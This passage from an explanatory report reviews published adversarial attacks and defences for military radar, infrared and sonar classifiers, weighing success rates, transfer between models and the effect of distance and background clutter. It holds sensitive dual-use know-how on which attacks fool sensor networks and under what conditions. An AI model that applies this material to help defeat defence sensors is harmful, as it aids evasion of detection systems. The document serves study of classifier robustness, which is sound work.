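Goodwin and colleagues, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, altered the signals in their 2018 study. They simulated 715 objects of four shapes (cylinders, cones, domed cylinders and hourglasses) and produced 1,000 SAR images of each. To measure robustness, they found the smallest change r that would make the network misclassify each image x and averaged its relative size:

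ρ = average of ‖r‖ / ‖x‖.

A higher ρ means that an attacker must change the image more to fool the network. The ordinary network scored 0.0201 and the one trained on disturbed signals scored 0.0213, a gain of about 6 percent, while accuracy fell from 89.6 to 87.1 percent. The best combination of methods also taught the network to represent similar targets in similar ways, and it scored 0.0224 with 88.9 percent accuracy. The scores varied between test runs by 0.001 to 0.003, about as much as the methods differed, so the gain may be partly chance. Because ρ was measured with changes to the finished image, it did not directly test resistance to the signal disturbances used in training.

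Later defences against pixel attacks did much better in their developers' own tests. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on attacked MSTAR images and shrank them to run on small processors, such as those in satellites. Before shrinking, the networks classified 92 to 98 percent of unaltered images correctly and 75 to 84 percent under a white-box pixel attack. Shrinking one of them to about an eighteenth of its size reduced its robustness by only 2.3 points. On a set of ship images with five classes and only 500 training examples, accuracy was 45 to 55 percent without an attack and about 39 to 42 percent under one.

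These figures come from the same type of attack that the researchers used in training. The results of Peng and colleagues show how little such protection can carry over to a different type:

| Training of the network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under a pixel attack | Under the strongest reflector attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 41.9% | 8.1% |
| On pixel attacks | 96.5% | 86.5% | 10.9% |
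| On simulated reflectors | 97.4% | 13.4% | 46.3% |

Training on pixel attacks barely helped the network resist reflectors, and training on reflectors made it much more vulnerable to pixel attacks. A designer who tested only against reflectors would have missed the second effect. A defender has to decide which changes an opponent could make before choosing a defence, and a good score against pixel edits is weak evidence that a network can resist physical attacks.

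Adversarial training gives only partial protection, even against digital attacks. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, Fudan University, 2026) slightly warps MSTAR images instead of adding noise to them. The warped images fooled eight undefended networks 78.6 percent of the time on average. Adversarial training cut the success rate against one of those networks from 81.7 to 63.0 percent. The researchers describe the warping as challenging to carry out on a real radar, so the result is better evidence of the defence's limits than of a present threat.

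### Giving the network less to misuse

A defender can also change the form in which the network receives the signal. This has worked in research on micro-Doppler, the small extra frequency shifts in an echo from parts that move differently from the body, such as a drone's rotors or a walking person's arms and legs. The pattern of these shifts can help identify the object.

In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024), Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues tested two networks on 1,752 recordings of people doing six activities, such as walking, sitting down and falling. The usual input is a Doppler-time map, which shows the speeds present at each moment. With that input, the networks were 86 and 89 percent accurate, and a white-box digital attack reduced both figures to zero. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to only 20 and 40 percent.

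The researchers then converted the maps into cadence-velocity diagrams, which show how often each speed recurs but not exactly when. Accuracy on unaltered recordings stayed about the same, at 88 and 85 percent. Under attack, accuracy was 58 and 27 percent without a defence, and 81 and 80 percent after adversarial training. Attacks also transferred less between the networks. An attack built on one undefended network cut the other's accuracy to about 40 percent with Doppler-time maps, but left it at 79 percent or more with cadence-velocity diagrams.

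The likely reason is that the diagrams remove details that a network could otherwise learn to depend on. With Doppler-time maps, shifting a recording by a few milliseconds cut the first network's accuracy from 86 to 76 percent, although the person's movement was the same. With the diagrams, the same shift lowered its accuracy by only three points. Deep networks are usually given all the available data and left to learn which parts matter, but here the discarded information had mostly helped the attacker.

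The recordings show people indoors, so the result may not carry over to drones or birds. The attacks altered processed data, and it is unknown what physical movement, if any, would cause the same changes in a real echo. The finding is still useful to a designer, because choosing a different input takes far less work than collecting new data.

### What classifiers learn from MSTAR

Most of the results above depend on MSTAR, and a classifier can do well on MSTAR without recognising the vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network that reached 99.1 percent accuracy. Shaya then blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image in both training and testing, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. The network still classified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing among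 ten types.

In the MSTAR data, each vehicle type has its own typical background, which is nearly the same in the training and test images. The network can therefore learn to identify a tank by the ground around it. Researchers have known about this problem since 2004, when Schumacher and Rosenbach warned against applying MSTAR results to real conditions. There is no public explanation of how the images came to have these backgrounds.

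Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each part of the image contributes. They divided every image into the vehicle (T), its radar shadow (S) and the surrounding clutter (C), and used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who cooperate. Let v be the network's score for the correct type when it sees only the listed regions, with ∅ meaning none of them. The credit due to clutter is then

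φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)].

Each bracket is the gain from adding clutter to the regions already in the input, and the weights average over every order in which the regions could be added. Across eight networks, clutter received 27 to 50 percent of the credit, and in four of them it received more than the vehicle.

Contrast is part of the explanation. The ratio of a vehicle's brightness to that of its surroundings differs between vehicle types but hardly differs between the training and test images, so networks can use it to tell the types apart. When Li and colleagues evened out the ratio, the networks relied less on clutter. The larger networks still used it, apparently because they could memorise its texture.

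Reliance on background clutter makes the attack results harder to interpret. *SAIPAS* attacked a compact network. In tests by Li and colleagues, clutter received 36 percent of the credit for the decisions of a network of that type. For the four vehicle types with the lowest contrast, including the vehicle in the image lowered the network's score for the correct answer. An attack on such a network at least partly exploits patterns the network learned from one set of images. Tests on MSTAR can't show whether a network with better training data would be harder or easier to fool. The Fudan researchers suggest that reliance on the background can even make a network look robust, because an attack that changes only the vehicle leaves the background intact.

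The RAND retraining result is open to doubt. The detector's test scenes consisted of MSTAR images pasted into larger backgrounds, so each vehicle may have kept the surrounding ground that helps identify it. The retrained detector could have recovered by learning to recognize the vehicle despite the reflection or by relying more on the ground, and the mAP score would be the same in both cases.

Larger data sets have not solved the problem. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) contains images of 40 vehicle types in several kinds of scenery, and its makers intend it to replace MSTAR, which they call outdated. When Shaya removed the vehicles from its images, the network was still 63.3 percent accurate, against 2.5 percent for guessing. Changing the scene separates the two explanations. A network trained in two simple settings was 96.8 percent accurate there and 22.8 percent accurate in factories, towns and woodland.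 Showing it only the vehicle raised its accuracy in the new settings to 30.8 percent, so the background was hurting its accuracy there. A larger model pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images relied on the background even more when tested on familiar scenes.

Changing the scene thus lowered the classifier's accuracy about as much as a strong attack did. Fooling rates are also less informative for a defender in the new scenes, because they count only images that the classifier identified correctly before the attack, which would be fewer than one in four.

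Viewing angle causes similar losses. In Shaya's tests with ATRNet-STAR, average accuracy was 57 percent when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest angle in the training data, and 26 percent when the difference was 45 degrees. The errors were worst when the training data covered 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but the nearest angle for the other ten was 45 degrees away. The network recognised those ten types only 9.0 percent of the time and labelled 89.5 percent of their images as one of the other 30. An opponent's newest vehicle is the one most likely to be missing from the training data, and an operator who had seen the network perform well on other types would have no warning that its answer was wrong.

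## How well do published attacks on infrared classifiers work?

Digital attacks fool infrared detectors about as easily as they fool radar classifiers. Unlike radar research, infrared research also includes published trials with real objects and a real camera. In one recent trial with a very high success rate, the camera was less than nine metres from its subject. Military sensors are used to detect objects kilometres away, so the value of such results depends on how the attack's effect changes with distance.

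### What a thermal camera records

An ordinary camera records reflected light, while a thermal camera mainly records the heat radiation that objects emit. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, write the radiation that arrives from one point on an object, at a given wavelength, as

L = τ · ε · B(T) + L_path.

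B(T) is what a perfect emitter would radiate at temperature T, and ε is the emissivity, which measures how close the surface comes to that ideal. The air lets through a share τ and adds some radiation of its own, L_path. Two neighbouring points on an object share the same air, so L_path cancels when one subtracts them, and the contrast between them is

ΔL = τ · (ε₁B(T₁) − ε₂B(T₂)).

A printed pattern therefore nearly disappears if its colours have the same temperature and emissivity. Any remaining contrast shrinks as τ falls with distance.

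Temperature patterns also change over time. Heat spreads from warm areas to cool ones in a time proportional to the square of the distance, so details half as wide fade about four times as fast. Sun, wind and a running engine shift the temperatures further. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, add that thermal cameras have low resolution and record one value per pixel instead of three. The camera in their trials had about 110,000 pixels, compared with roughly two million in high-definition video. They conclude that an attacker can't reproduce in heat the fine textures that many visible-light attacks depend on.

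### One pattern over the whole picture

Van Lier and colleagues at TNO tested a digital attack on mid-wave infrared video, which suits warm objects such as vehicles. Their recordings, from a public database, show seven military and two civilian vehicles, each driving in a circle 100 metres across, at distances of 1 to 4.5 kilometres. They attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detection network, which they had adapted to these videos.

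In one paper, researchers computed a single faint pattern from the vehicles at 1.5 kilometres and added it to every frame at the other distances. On average, mean average precision (mAP) fell from 55 to 7 percent. They then computed a pattern from two vehicle types and added it to images of the other seven, and mAP fell from 62 to 2 percent. The paper's abstract gives a median reduction above 95 percent for both tests. The detailed results support that figure for vehicle types, but the median across distances is about 90 percent.

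These relative reductions are weak evidence where the detector was already poor. At 4.5 kilometres the reduction was 100 percent, but the detector had scored only 10 percent to begin with. The fall from 86 to 9 percent at 1 kilometre is much stronger evidence.

The researchers also tested other disturbances of the same strength. Random noise reduced mAP by less than 1 percent on average. Their own pattern, with its values shuffled, reduced it by 16 percent, so most of the damage came from the arrangement of the values.

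The attack requires a complete copy of the detector and access to the camera or its data stream. No object in the scene could have the same effect, because the pattern covers the whole picture.

The study also shows how mAP can mislead. With the faintest pattern tested, mAP fell from 59 to 39 percent. But at the one confidence threshold for which the researchers also reported results, the detector found 72 percent of the vehicles, compared with 70 percent without the attack, and a larger share of its detections were correct. The improvement may be chance, since results varied a lot between distances, but an operator working at that threshold would probably not have lost anything.

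Van Lier and colleagues point out weaknesses in their attack. The pattern contains finer detail than camera optics normally let through, so a defender might notice unusually large compressed files. An operator might become suspicious if every vehicle vanished, including ordinary traffic. The attack also doesn't apply to software that detects movement without a neural network, and its effect on newer and more accurate detectors is unknown.

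The pattern also had to match the sensor. The researchers trained a separate detector for each kind of recording, computed a pattern for each, and then swapped the patterns. The table gives the average reduction in mAP.

| Pattern computed on | Tested on infrared, day | Tested on infrared, night | Tested on visible light, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
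| Visible light, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

The visible-light pattern was almost useless against infrared. Even with the same type of infrared camera, a change from day to night removed more than half of the effect. Some of the loss may be due to the change of detector, since the experiment didn't separate the two changes.

Digital attacks can also make a model report something that isn't there. In *InfraPatch*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) attacked ten models that describe infrared images or answer questions about them. They tried to make each model report a giraffe, and succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of the cases where the model had not reported one before. The attacker knew everything about the models, and the 300 images were ordinary photographs that software had converted to look like infrared. The researchers say they make no claim about physical attacks.

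### People a few metres from the camera

Hu and colleagues tested UPPA, a physical attack on infrared pedestrian detectors. A person wore the attack's pattern outdoors while a camera on a tripod took 232 images from seven distances between 4.8 and 8.4 metres. They counted the attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 50 percent for a person it would otherwise have found.

The reported overall success rate is 92.59 percent. The attack succeeded every time up to 6 metres, about 97 percent of the time at around 7 metres, and 85 percent of the time at 8.4 metres. These figures average about 95 percent, which doesn't quite match the overall rate. The researchers attribute the decline to the person appearing smaller in the image, which blurs the contrasts.

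The 232 images are a narrow test because one camera took them all and the researchers used only one detector, YOLOv3. Physical attacks usually do worse than digital ones, but this attack did better in the physical trial than on stored images, where it fooled the detector 62 percent of the time. This is probably because the outdoor trial, with a person close to the camera, was an easier test than the varied street scenes in the stored images.

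In the digital tests, the researchers attacked nine detectors on five sets of infrared images. The average success rate ranged from 53 to 78 percent across the sets, but varied much more between detectors. On one set, the attack fooled Faster R-CNN 90 percent of the time and DETR 20 percent. DETR is a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of an image to every other part, and the researchers suggest that this dilutes the effect of a local disturbance. The protection is only partial, since the attack fooled a related transformer 72 percent of the time on night scenes.

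The attack in this study required the detector's confidence scores for many trial images, but not its weights. An opponent could seldom get those scores from a military system and would have to rely on transfer, computing the pattern on one detector and using it against another. A pattern computed on YOLOv3 fooled the other eight detectors 14 to 63 percent of the time.

The trial is weak evidence about attacks on distant military objects. A person 1.7 metres tall at 8.4 metres fills as much of the picture as a seven-metre vehicle at about 35 metres through the same lens. A longer lens would make a distant vehicle look larger but couldn't restore the contrast lost in the air. The researchers also removed pedestrians less than 120 pixels tall from their main set of images, because very small targets made training and testing unstable. On the camera in their physical trial, 120 pixels would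 be about 40 percent of the height of the picture. An infrared warning sensor may have to recognise an object that covers only a few pixels, and the study includes no comparable test.

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier physical attacks that fooled infrared detectors of vehicles as well as pedestrians. It is hard to say which attack is strongest. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) criticises the inconsistent evaluation protocols of earlier infrared studies and proposes a standard set of measures.

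### How distance weakens an attack

The clearest evidence on distance comes from Zhang and colleagues at RAND, who filmed a Jeep in visible light from a drone at altitudes of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Their patterns had worked almost perfectly in digital tests but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them.

Even at lower altitudes, the attack did not always hide the vehicle. In one example from 100 feet, the detector detected the Jeep as two separate objects. This counts as an error in a test of location accuracy, but an operator would still know that something was there.

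Zhang and colleagues compare their flights, at distances of up to 0.4 kilometres, with a plausible military case in which the sensor is 250 kilometres away. They estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field at that range, which rules out moving vehicles. They extrapolate from one vehicle and one method of attack. Distance should weaken infrared attacks too, because a pattern on an object shrinks in the image along with the object. Infrared cameras usually have fewer pixels, so with the same field of view the attack would probably stop working at a shorter distance.

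The TNO attack does not contradict this, although a pattern computed at 1.5 kilometres still worked at 4 kilometres. TNO added its pattern to the image after the camera had taken it, so the pattern kept its full size and strength however far away the vehicle was. The result shows that one digital pattern can work on vehicles of many apparent sizes, but it is not evidence that a physical attack would work over the same distances.

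Zhang and colleagues suggest that defenders run detectors on the same image at several scales and compare the results, since a pattern is unlikely to work at every scale. They also report that they couldn't reproduce some published attacks, and they suspect that the papers showed only their best examples.

### How often the attack has to work

The RAND estimate of one detection every 3.3 seconds, for an attack that works on 99 percent of frames, assumes that frames fail independently. On that assumption, the probability of at least one detection in ten seconds, or 300 frames, is

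1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

Neighbouring frames are too alike for that, and van Lier and colleagues trained their detector on only every fifteenth frame for this reason. As a rough model, suppose that the attack works or fails for half a second at a time, that is, for 15 frames together. The average rate of detection stays the same, but the detections come in bursts about 50 seconds apart. The probability of any detection in ten seconds falls to

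1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18.

A vehicle crossing a gap between two buildings could easily go unseen. But the bursts also help the defender, because a tracker may accept a new object only after several detections close together, to avoid false alarms. If the rule is three detections within ten frames, independent failures of the attack would satisfy it only about once every 16 minutes, while each half-second burst would satisfy it at once. Isolated detections are more useful when the tracker is already following the vehicle and needs only occasional confirmation. The RAND conclusion that a good tracking program could cope therefore depends on the tracker's rules as well as on the attack.

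In the RAND flights, the attack failed consistently above a certain altitude. A sensor that changes its distance or angle may therefore pass through long stretches in which the attack always fails and others in which it nearly always works, so a single average success rate would not describe either accurately.

### Training a detector on the physics of heat

Hu and colleagues also tested defences. Retraining YOLOv3 on attacked images reduced their attack's success rate from 86 to 28 percent. They then computed a new pattern against the retrained detector, and this adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeded 37 percent of the time. A different defence, which tries to find the disturbance and paint over it, left the success rate at 66 percent.

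Zhao and colleagues propose adding physical knowledge to adversarial training. The brightness of a car or a person in an infrared image changes with the weather, but the order of the two often stays the same. The researchers measure how dependable that order is with

φ = |1 − 2Φ(−(μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))|.

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of two types of object, σ₁ and σ₂ are their spreads, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result, φ, is the absolute difference between the probability that the first type is brighter and the probability that the second is. If the averages differ by exactly the combined spread, the type with the higher average is brighter in 84 percent of images and φ is 0.68. If φ is 0, either type is equally likely to be brighter.

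During training, the method compares the order of brightness in the areas the detector has marked with the true order. It gives more weight to images where the two orders differ and to images with reliable brightness relations. The table shows mAP on 4,200 street scenes for YOLO-v8, a newer detector in the same family as YOLOv3.

| Training | Unaltered images | Digital attack with full knowledge | Blurred images |
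|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.6% | 11.8% | 57.3% |
| Existing adversarial training | 71.2% | 61.3% | 43.9% |
| The same, with heat relations | 73.9% | 69.9% | 52.4% |

Heat relations improved on the existing method in every column. Compared with ordinary training, they still lowered scores by almost eight points on unaltered images and five on blurred ones. The drop on blurred images matters for long-range sensors, because distant objects look blurred even without an attack.

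The protection was much weaker against a type of attack that the training had not included. Zhao and colleagues tried a patch attack developed for physical use on images of pedestrians. It succeeded 71 percent of the time against the existing method and 66 percent against theirs. Detectors designed for infrared needed protection as much as the general ones. After ordinary training, one of these, the small-target detector EFLNet, fell from 88 to 6 percent under the digital attack. With heat relations, it scored 83 percent on unaltered images and 66 percent under attack.

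All of these tests used driving and pedestrian scenes. The researchers expect less benefit where the relative heat of objects is unstable, in extreme temperatures, or when a hot object covers a large part of the view. Military scenes may well be less stable, because a vehicle that is brighter than its surroundings when its engine is running may be darker after a cold night. The opponent also decides when the engine runs and may use that to hide from a thermal camera, which the drivers and pedestrians in the training data had no reason to do.

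## How well do published attacks on acoustic classifiers work?

Researchers can make most published acoustic classifiers fail by editing the input recordings. They have seldom tested whether these attacks still work when the disturbance must first travel through air or water. For sonar, the public evidence consists of a handful of studies on stored data.

### What armed forces listen for

Passive sonar records the sounds already in the water, so a navy can watch a stretch of sea without revealing its own position. Software then tries to identify each ship by its noise. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Techniques for Passive Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (Song and Mohsin, 2025) reports that researchers increasingly use deep learning for this task.

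Active sonar sends out pulses and measures the echoes. Side-scan sonar is a type of active sonar that builds an image of the seabed on both sides of a moving vehicle, and these images can help find mines. Low frequencies travel further but high frequencies show finer detail, so the choice of frequency is a compromise (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024, in their survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*).

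On land, microphones can pick up a drone or a gunshot without a clear view of it. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) names the detection of gunfire and explosions as a use for sound classifiers. A network that monitors continuously for drones needs a very low false-alarm rate. The attacks described below used everyday sounds, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on drone and gunfire detectors.

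### Between the source and the microphone

An attacker outside the system can only add sound to the scene. If s is the target's sound, p the attacker's sound and n the background noise, the microphone records

m = r₁ ∗ s + r₂ ∗ p + n.

The star denotes convolution, which here adds up delayed and weakened copies of a sound, one for each path it takes. The functions r₁ and r₂ describe the paths to the microphone from the target and from the attacker. In a room, such a function depends on the positions of the source and microphone and on the room's shape and surfaces. *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization* (Shor, Baskin and Bronstein, 2025) uses this kind of function to model an attack. The attacker chooses p, which reaches the classifier as r₂ ∗ p.

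Echoes can greatly change a sound before it reaches a microphone. At 1,000 hertz, a sound wave in air is about 34 centimetres long, so an echo that travels 17 centimetres farther than the direct sound arrives half a wave late and weakens the tone. Other frequencies may grow stronger at the same spot, and the pattern changes when the microphone moves. An adversarial perturbation that relies on a precise balance of frequencies therefore arrives with that balance altered.

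Distance weakens the disturbance too. In open air, sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, and high frequencies fade faster. If a ship is 10 decibels louder than the background at the hydrophone, and the disturbance is 20 decibels weaker than the ship, then the disturbance is 10 decibels below the background, or a tenth of its power. It can still do harm, because random noise disrupts a network far less than a computed disturbance does. Echoes are probably the bigger obstacle, since they alter the disturbance itself.

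Underwater, sound also reflects from the surface and the seabed, and differences in temperature and salinity bend its path. These conditions change while a ship passes. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *A scheme to analyze the influence of ocean sound propagation* that such changes severely affect the classification of passive sonar targets. The changes therefore hinder the defender's classifier as well as the attacker.

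### Edited recordings of everyday sounds

Subramanian and colleagues attacked five networks that sort sound clips into 41 categories, such as cello, telephone and tearing. The networks labelled 81 to 90 percent of unaltered test clips correctly. The researchers knew everything about each network and edited 246 recordings directly. Their two strongest methods changed the label almost every time, with disturbances more than 40 decibels weaker than the clip. White noise with over a hundred times the power of those disturbances, 20 decibels weaker than the clip, changed the label 21 percent of the time.

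When the researchers tried disturbances built for one network on another, at most 10 percent succeeded, and almost none worked on the one network that took raw sound as input instead of a spectrogram. According to the paper's abstract, the attacks are very effective across the models, but that is true only of attacks computed separately for each one.

The wrong label also did not have to resemble the true sound. Making a network mistake a cello for a violin took about as much disturbance as making it mistake the cello for a drum. Anyone who played the clip would probably notice the error, but that helps a defender only if someone has time to listen.

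By 2025, researchers were attacking detectors that mark when each sound starts and stops. Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, tried to insert or delete one event in a three-second passage without disturbing the rest of the detector's output. Such an attack could delete the sound of a door being forced from a surveillance system's output. They edited 1,000 recordings with full knowledge of the two detectors they were attacking. The attack changed 81.8 percent of the targeted time steps on one detector and 91.8 percent on the other.

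They also report "editing precision" of 95 and 99 percent, which counts every part of the output correctly left unchanged as a success. Their figures imply that the attack targeted only about 2 percent of the output for the first detector and 3 percent for the second, so an attack that did nothing would have scored about 98 and 97 percent. The success rates are much better evidence of what the attack achieved.

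Simple processing weakened the attack. Reducing the sampling rate, the number of measurements per second, cut its success rate to 72.0 percent on the first detector and 50.9 percent on the second. Adding random noise barely lowered the success rate on the first detector and left it at 80.9 percent on the second. The researchers didn't test an attack adapted to these defences.

### A drone that navigates by its own noise

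Shor and colleagues modelled how an attacker's sound travels through the air to a drone's microphones. The drone finds its position in a known room from the sound of its own rotors and the echoes off the walls. An outside network that detects drones has a different task, but the attacker's sound must still travel through the air to its microphones.

In the study, a single loudspeaker repeated the same sound regardless of the drone's position. The attacker knew the drone's network completely and used an acoustic model of the room to compute how the sound would reach the drone. This was a simulated-physical attack, so nobody played the sound to a flying drone. The drone's average position error rose from 4.87 to 37.4 percent of the room's width. A drone that always reported the middle of a square room would have an error of 29 percent measured per coordinate, or 41 percent measured as total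 distance. The strongest attack therefore left the drone with little useful information about its position.

Background noise didn't weaken the strongest attack much. As the researchers added white noise, up to half the strength of the drone's signal, the error under attack stayed between 35 and 37 percent, while the error without an attack tripled to 14.7 percent. The test is weaker evidence about real noise, such as wind or passing vehicles, and the attacker could already account for echoes using an accurate model of the room. The study also covered only two dimensions and assumed the drone knew which way it was facing.

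The proposed defence uses the fact that the drone controls its own sound. Let m_j(t) be the recording at time t when all the rotors run j time steps late, and let σ(t) be the attacker's sound at the microphone. At time j, the delayed rotors make the same sound that they would have made at time 0 without the delay. Subtracting the two recordings cancels the rotor noise:

m_j(j) − m_0(0) = σ(j) − σ(0).

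By repeating this for every delay, the drone can recover the attacker's sound, apart from one constant, and remove it from its recording. This reduced the error to below 6 percent, almost its level without an attack. But recovering a single disturbance takes several seconds, and the researchers didn't test an attacker who changes the sound during that time.

The method could work for other sensors that can vary the signal they send out, possibly including active sonar. Passive sonar and microphone networks can't use it, because the sound they need to identify comes from the opponent.

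### Ordinary noise against a computed attack

Zhang and colleagues at RAND compared an adversarial attack with much cruder ways of spoiling a recording. Their notional system intercepts radio messages and identifies the speaker. It was right 82 percent of the time on average on clips from 100 Mandarin speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
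| Adversarial attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The researchers conclude that adversarial attacks on such systems do less than ordinary signal manipulation, even in the attacker's best case. Their test doesn't quite support this, because they computed the attack against a different kind of model, one that turns speech into text. It worked very well on that model, which transcribed a clip of someone saying "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". The fall from 82 to 70 percent shows how much of the effect carried over to speaker identification. An attack computed for the speaker-identification model might have done far more damage. The comparison also depends on how much static the researchers chose to add.

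They also tried the attack over the air, playing the clips into a microphone and sending them by radio, and it failed. But the unaltered clips also arrived with too much static for the transcription software, so the trial doesn't show whether the attack failed because it was fragile or because the radio link was poor. The RAND study cites another group's attack on speaker recognition that worked over the air 70 to 100 percent of the time, but adds that such experiments typically take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker right next to the microphone.

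Despite these weaknesses, the RAND results are a good reason to test ordinary degradation first. Noise, distance and poor recordings routinely affect a listening system, even without an opponent. They also affect a disturbance played through air or water, so interpreting an attack's success rate requires knowing how the classifier performs under the same conditions without the attack. An opponent has no need for a more sophisticated attack if plain static causes as many errors.

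Many failures of this kind are also easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues suggest training the model on many sampling rates, or converting every recording to the lowest one before analysis. They found that simple statistics could easily detect static, low volume and reduced sampling, while adversarial clips were much harder to tell from normal ones. A classifier that passes tests with ordinary noise may still be easy to attack, as Subramanian and colleagues' networks were.

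### Ships and the seabed

*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023), from China's National University of Defense Technology, is the main public test of attacks on ship-noise classifiers. The researchers attacked four networks, with full knowledge of each, by altering the spectrograms of real recordings. Without an attack, the networks were over 90 percent accurate on the ShipsEar collection and about 78 percent accurate on DeepShip, a larger one. The strongest alterations, still at least 14 decibels weaker than the signal, reduced accuracy to below 25 percent on ShipsEar and below 20 percent on DeepShip.

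The attack in this study edits spectrograms, raising some values and lowering others. Nobody tested it by sending sound through water, and some of the edits would be very hard to produce that way. To lower a value in a real recording, an opponent would have to cancel part of the ship's noise at the hydrophone with a sound that arrived exactly out of phase. The success rates therefore show how sensitive the networks are to such edits, but are little help in estimating how often an opponent at sea would succeed.

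The recordings are also a narrow basis for any claim about naval sonar. According to *Guiding the underwater acoustic target recognition with interpretable contrastive learning* (2024), ShipsEar has 90 recordings of 11 vessel types, nearly three hours in all, and DeepShip has 47 hours from 265 ships, all cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers or tugs. Under attack, the networks often mistook tankers for cargo ships, which would matter much less to a navy than mistaking a submarine for a fishing boat.

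The networks may have been recognising more than the ships. The researchers cut the recordings into five-second clips and used 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, so clips from one recording could end up in both sets. A network could then score well by learning the background of each recording. The researchers' analysis suggests that one of the four networks relied on background noise, much as radar classifiers rely on the ground around the vehicles in MSTAR. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024), where "adversarial" refers to a training method, provides a fixed division of ShipsEar into training and test data. It also lists the distance, water depth and wind speed for some of the recordings, which other researchers could use to measure how each condition affects accuracy.

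A different input helped somewhat, as it did in the radar studies of human movement. When the networks were given a compressed summary of the spectrogram that is common in speech recognition, they were about as accurate as with the original input and resisted small disturbances better. The strongest disturbances still cut accuracy to below 30 percent.

Attacks on side-scan sonar have also been digital. *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023) limits the attacker to altering three quantities in a model of how sonar images form, then regenerating the image. The attack reduced a network's accuracy on three categories to 7.3 percent in one step and to zero when repeated. The resulting images are more plausible than ones with arbitrary pixel changes, but an opponent would still have to produce the attack's changes on a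 real seabed.

*ROSAR* (Aubard, Antal and colleagues, 2024) used real sonar images of harbour walls in Portugal. Some were recorded in a storm, when the sonar kept leaving the water and producing black lines across the image. The researchers computed disturbances that spread over the whole image or dimmed selected lines, and retrained the detector on the disturbed images. They also retrained it on images with adversarial patches. The table gives the detector's performance on unattacked images.

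| Training | Correct detections, clean images | False detections, clean images | Correct detections, storm images | False detections, storm images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 76 | 74% | 143 |
| Whole-image disturbances | 54% | 15 | 53% | 32 |
| Dimmed lines | 53% | 24 | 56% | 46 |
| Patches | 39% | 4 | 42% | 18 |

The researchers describe the retrained detectors as more reliable because false detections fell sharply and average precision mostly held steady or rose. For a warning system, the loss of correct detections could matter more. After retraining on dimmed lines, the detector made over a third fewer correct detections on clean images, while the average dimming needed to fool it rose from about 7 to 10 percent. The true tolerance may be lower, since the researchers counted the detector as safe whenever their attack failed for two minutes.

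In their survey, Aubard and colleagues found only four studies of adversarial methods for sonar as of late 2024, and one of those used artificial noise mainly to improve training. None of the attacks described here sent a disturbance through water to a real sonar.

Ordinary changes at sea can reduce a detector's accuracy about as much as an attack can. The survey cites a test in which a detector trained to find pipelines in side-scan images reached an average precision of 98 percent on its training data, but only 15 percent on images taken on another date and from a different altitude.

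## Is it easier to deceive the sensor than its classifier?

Deceiving the sensor is usually easier. Decoys, camouflage and jamming are much older than machine learning, and they mislead both people and software because they change what the sensor measures. An attack that fools only the classifier makes most sense where no person looks at the data. Some drones in the war in Ukraine now operate partly without a person looking at the data, so experience with older systems may be a poor guide to them.

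### Changing what the sensor measures

The Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, a small American missile, first flew in a test in 1999, more than a decade before neural networks dominated image recognition. Griessel (2026) explains in *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* that aircraft release the decoy ahead of them and its signals make an opposing radar show a full-sized aircraft. Several decoys together can make a raid look larger than it is. The manufacturer is returning the decoy to production because of the wars in Ukraine and Iran. The decoy would mislead even a radar operator who had no learned software.

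No analyst or program can separate decoys from real targets better than the data allow. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

e = ½(1 − D).

D is the total variation distance between the readings from real targets and the readings from decoys. It is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of readings, and it ranges from 0, when the readings are indistinguishable, to 1, when they never overlap. The best possible judge is wrong 10 percent of the time if D is 0.8 and does no better than a coin toss if D is 0.

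A decoy maker tries to reduce D, and the defender can raise it again only by measuring something more. Retraining can bring a poor classifier closer to the limit set by D but not past it. An adversarial example leaves D large, so retraining can help, as it did with RAND's radar detector.

Jamming is cruder than using a decoy. The jammer transmits noise that masks the echo, so real targets and empty sky produce much the same readings. In a CFAR test, the noise raises the average power of the neighbouring cells, so a weak echo no longer stands out from them. However, operators often notice jamming and then know that someone is interfering, even if they can't see what it is hiding.

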